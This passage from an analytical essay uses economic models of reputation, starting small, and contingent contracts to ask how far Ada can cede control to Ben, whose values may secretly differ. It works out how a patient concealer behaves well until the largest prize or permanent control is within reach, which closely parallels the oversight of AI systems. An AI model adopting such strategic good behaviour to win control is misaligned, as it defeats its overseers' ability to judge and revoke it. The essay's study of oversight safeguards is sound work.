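The obvious next step is to give Ben a little control, see how he uses it, and give him more if he uses it well. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this kind of trust. In its models, one person must decide whether to rely on another whose motives are uncertain, and only actions can show reliability. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate, valuable information or useful services. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract, but at some point a person may benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built.

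Morris (2001) writes in *Political Correctness* that, in Sobel's model and a later version of it, an adviser whose interests are opposed to the decision-maker's sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

Suppose Ada plans three one-year terms in which Ben could take 10, 30 and 100 from her. If he betrays her, he gains whatever she loses, but she finds out by the end of the year and never trusts him again. Each year there is also a 10% chance that the arrangement ends for unrelated reasons. If Ben wants only what he can take, he could have 10 in the first year, but he can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 by waiting until the third, so he will serve Ada faithfully for two years and then betray her.

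She can't learn from his two good years whether he is this patient enemy, though they may rule out his being an impatient one. If half of all people with different values would take the 10 immediately and no ally would do anything similar, a clean first year has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of his being an ally. Everyone with different values who remains after that year is patient, so a clean second year has a ratio of 1.

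If he could do 30 worth of damage to Ada in each of the three years, he would betray her at once, because 30 now is worth more to him than a 90% chance of 30 next year. If he didn't betray her in the first year, that would be good evidence that he isn't that kind of enemy. Ada would risk more at the start, 30 instead of 10, but would never risk 100.

The same reasoning limits how fast the stakes can grow. An enemy does better to act now than to wait a year if 0.9 times next year's stake is less than the present one, so Ada could raise the stakes by up to about 11% a year and still expect an enemy to act early. She could raise them faster if she sometimes ended the arrangement at random, but she would then lose some years of a good Ben's service. No such schedule works if it ends in permanent control. If Ben knows that ten years of good behavior will earn him control worth 3,000, he will behave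 well for those ten years even if his values are terrible, as long as he is patient.

### When stakes should rise steeply

Other economic models support the steep increase that this calculation counts against. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias and depends on an adviser for information. This resembles the foundation's situation after Ada has ceded control, if Ben makes the decisions but still needs her reports.

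In each round, the right decision is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the adviser knows which. The adviser wants the decision to be right, but a biased decision-maker wants it higher by *b*. The loss is the squared error times the importance of the round. The adviser tells the truth until she sees a biased decision, and after that reveals nothing.

With two rounds, a biased decision-maker who behaves well in the first gives up *b*² times its importance. If he follows his bias instead, he has to guess in the second, which costs him an extra 1/4 of that round's importance. He is indifferent when

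$\frac{\text{importance of round 2}}{\text{importance of round 1}} = 4b^2$

The same ratio applies to each later pair of rounds. If *b* is above 1/2, the stakes grow, because only a more important future can induce him to behave well now. If *b* is below 1/2, he gives up so little by behaving well that the stakes can shrink. With three rounds and a bias of 1, the rounds carry about 5%, 19% and 76% of the total stakes. With a bias of 0.4, they carry about 49%, 31% and 20%.

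One example in the paper has ten rounds, a bias of 1 and a 90% chance that the decision-maker is biased. Even a biased decision-maker behaves perfectly for the first six rounds, so the adviser's confidence that he is unbiased stays at 10%. Those rounds carry only about 0.4% of the total stakes. From the seventh round, a biased decision-maker begins to risk biased decisions. If he makes none before the last round, her confidence still reaches only 50%, and that round carries three-quarters of the stakes.

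Atakan and colleagues recommend starting small because it keeps a biased decision-maker behaving well and the adviser telling him the truth. The adviser doesn't want to expose him early because she could then no longer usefully inform him. Ada might accept this if she mainly wants good service and could tolerate the final betrayal, but starting small is a poor way to find out whether Ben is fit for permanent control. Atakan and colleagues contrast their model with a 2004 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which an agent with bad intentions has no reason to build a reputation. In that model, it can be best to hand over control unconditionally and see what the agent does.

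Experiments also support starting small. According to Atakan and colleagues, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better if they both cooperate. The results supported their theory that players do best when the first round has lower stakes. In a 2016 follow-up, participants who could set the stakes themselves chose to start small. The setting differs from Ada's, however, because nobody in a two-round game can spend years building trust to win something much larger.

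### Tests that make allies less honest

Watching Ben can also change what he tells Ada, even if he shares her values. Morris describes a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, a policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will give less weight to her later advice on other subjects. She may recommend affirmative action just to keep that later advice from being discounted, even though she cares only about good policy.

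Ben could be in the position of the adviser in Morris's model. If he shares Ada's values and knows that the risky plan is worth 70 and the safe plan 40, recommending the safe plan gives up 30. But if Ada sees support for risky plans as a sign that he ignores distant harm, recommending the risky plan might lose him her trust on later decisions worth more than 30. He would then recommend the safe plan. In Morris's model, the suspicious recommendation damages the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be correct. If the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

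Morris finds that watching an adviser restrains a bad one and helps identify them as bad, but makes a good one less sincere. Any of these effects can be the largest. The loss of sincerity gives the decision-maker a reason to promise not to use what she learns about the adviser, if she can make the promise believable. Ada could agree in advance to ignore Ben's advice about the risky plan when she decides on his next term, and judge him on other matters.

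### Agreements that need no diagnosis

Ada may be able to get some of the benefit of Ben's knowledge without finding out why they disagree. In a *contingent contract*, the terms depend on a future event, so each side can bet on its own forecast.

Suppose the foundation will run a trial of the risky plan in one district. Ben gives the trial a 0.8 chance of success and Ada gives it 0.5. They have 10 million to spend next year, and each thinks they would spend it better than the other. They could control 5 million each, or they could agree that Ben controls 8 million and Ada 2 million if the trial succeeds, and that Ada controls all 10 million if it fails. Under that agreement, Ben expects to control 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 million, and Ada expects to control 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 million. Both prefer this to an even split, whatever the reason for their disagreement.

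Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a general result about such agreements. Two parties with different beliefs and values are building a machine that will act for both. They want its policy to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own beliefs and values, without being worse for the other.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, all of it 30, and none 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that gave their interests fixed weights couldn't follow this policy, because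 the colour only determines whose prediction was right.

Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability they gave to what the machine then observed. If we scale Ada's and Ben's weights so that they add up to 1, Ben's new weight after an observation *o* is

$w'_{Ben} = \frac{w_{Ben}\,P_{Ben}(o)}{w_{Ben}\,P_{Ben}(o) + w_{Ada}\,P_{Ada}(o)}$

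This is Bayes' theorem with the weights in place of prior probabilities. The proof treats the machine as uncertain whether it is in a world that follows Ada's beliefs, where it should serve her values, or one that follows Ben's, where it should serve his.

If they start with equal weights and the trial succeeds, Ben's weight becomes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.25), or about 62%, and Ada's becomes 38%. If the trial fails, Ben's falls to 29% and Ada's rises to 71%. Before the trial, each expects to end up with a weight of about 55% on average, so both would sign. If they had the same beliefs and differed only in values, the weights would never change.

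This is useful to Ada because she doesn't have to trust Ben's account of himself. The risk is that good forecasts give more weight to Ben's values as well as his beliefs. If he is well informed and cares nothing for distant people, the foundation will gradually do less for them. Ada agreed to this only because she expected to win the bet. If value is fragile, she should limit how far the weights can move, or keep the largest decisions out of the agreement.

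Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from each other. If Ben has visited clinics that Ada hasn't, she should ask what he saw before she bets against him. The result doesn't ensure that they report their beliefs honestly. It also doesn't ensure that the deal is fair, since a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. Ada still has to compare any offer with what she would get by refusing it.

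### What accepting or refusing a deal reveals

Eliaz and Spiegler (*Speculative Contracts*, 2005) also treat contingent contracts as bets between people with different prior beliefs. They interpret a menu of such contracts as a way for one side to find out what the other believes. Ada could offer Ben a choice between 5 million whatever happens and 8 million only if the trial succeeds. If he wants to control as much money as possible, he should choose the second option whenever he gives success a probability above 5/8. If he says 0.8 but believes 0.5, he would expect only 4 million from the second option and turn it down.

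His refusal is therefore some evidence that he exaggerated his confidence, but he may have other reasons. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013) point out that a clause about one event can make it harder to renegotiate if something else happens, because the outcome in the clause becomes a reference point. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are less likely to reach a contingent agreement when their concerns about the relationship and about being held accountable are out of balance. Ben might find it distasteful to bet against a friend, or doubt that Ada will judge the trial fairly.

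Accepting the contract proves even less about Ben's values. He will accept if he expects the trial to succeed, and he can expect that whether or not he cares about distant harm. If he has talked himself into a 0.8 probability of success, he will accept readily. He might accept even at a probability of 0.5, if control would be worth twice as much to him after a success. He would then value the bet at 0.5 × 2 × 8 = 8 and the certain 5 million at 0.5 × 2 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

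If 70% of allies and 50% of people with different values would accept the deal, Ben's refusal would raise Ada's probability of a value difference from 20% to 29%, and his acceptance would lower it to 15%. These rates are invented, but the real ones are probably not far apart, because the deal suits people whatever their values. Ada therefore can't learn much about Ben's values from his answer.

### A procedure for deciding

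Ada can now decide how much control to cede:

1. *Look for an alternative.* She asks whether Ben could simply tell her what he knows, or whether a contingent contract would gain her almost as much as ceding control.
2. *Set a limit for each stage.* She works out separate limits for one choice, a fixed term and permanent control.
3. *Combine the evidence.* She groups together tests that the same concealer would pass and gives each group one joint ratio. She includes the results that went against Ben. She gives little weight to good conduct at a time when he could expect a larger prize later.
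4. *Cede the largest stage whose limit is above her odds.* If her odds are too high for any stage, she keeps control.
5. *Write down how control returns.* She does this before the term begins.
6. *Start again at renewal.* She doesn't promise a larger stage as a reward for good behaviour.

To cede a single choice to Ben, Ada should name the plan, the budget and the date on which his authority ends. She can do this even if her tests have shown nothing, but she should check that it really is a single choice. For example, she should treat a plan that lets Ben appoint the foundation's next director as ceding permanent control.

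A fixed term deserves its higher limit only if Ada can really take control back. She and Ben should agree on these conditions:

- *Control returns by default.* Ben's authority ends on a set date unless Ada renews it, so he gains nothing by delaying a decision about renewal.
- *Ben can't change the terms.* Ada keeps legal ownership of the money and the power to appoint the board.
- *Irreversible acts need her consent.* Dessein's finding against vetoes doesn't cover decisions like these.
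- *Someone else measures the results.* The term should last long enough for harm to show before renewal, and the people who look for it shouldn't work for Ben.
- *Certain acts end the term early.* These include hiding conclusive evidence, exceeding the budget, interfering with the measurements and trying to extend his own authority.
- *Ada needn't prove bad motives.* Poor forecasts are enough.

Even small doubts about these conditions can change the decision. If there is a 5% chance that Ada couldn't get control back, the expected loss from a Ben with different values rises from 300 to 0.95 × 300 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 435, and the limit on the odds falls from 0.1 to about 0.07. Ada could still cede control for the year if the odds were 0.021, but if they were 0.083, even a 3% chance of losing control for good would be too high.

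Ada should compare the gain from permanent control with what she would get by renewing Ben's term every year. If making his control permanent would be worth only 5 more to her and could lose her 2,700 more, the limit is 5/2,700, or about 0.002. From a starting probability of 20%, she would need a joint ratio of 135, and Ben's record under revocable terms could supply only a small part of that. Permanent control makes sense only if two conditions hold. Yearly renewal would have to lose most of the gain, perhaps because events move too fast to review, and Ada would need strong evidence that a patient concealer couldn't have produced. Unless both hold, she should keep renewing the term for as long as Ben meets its conditions.
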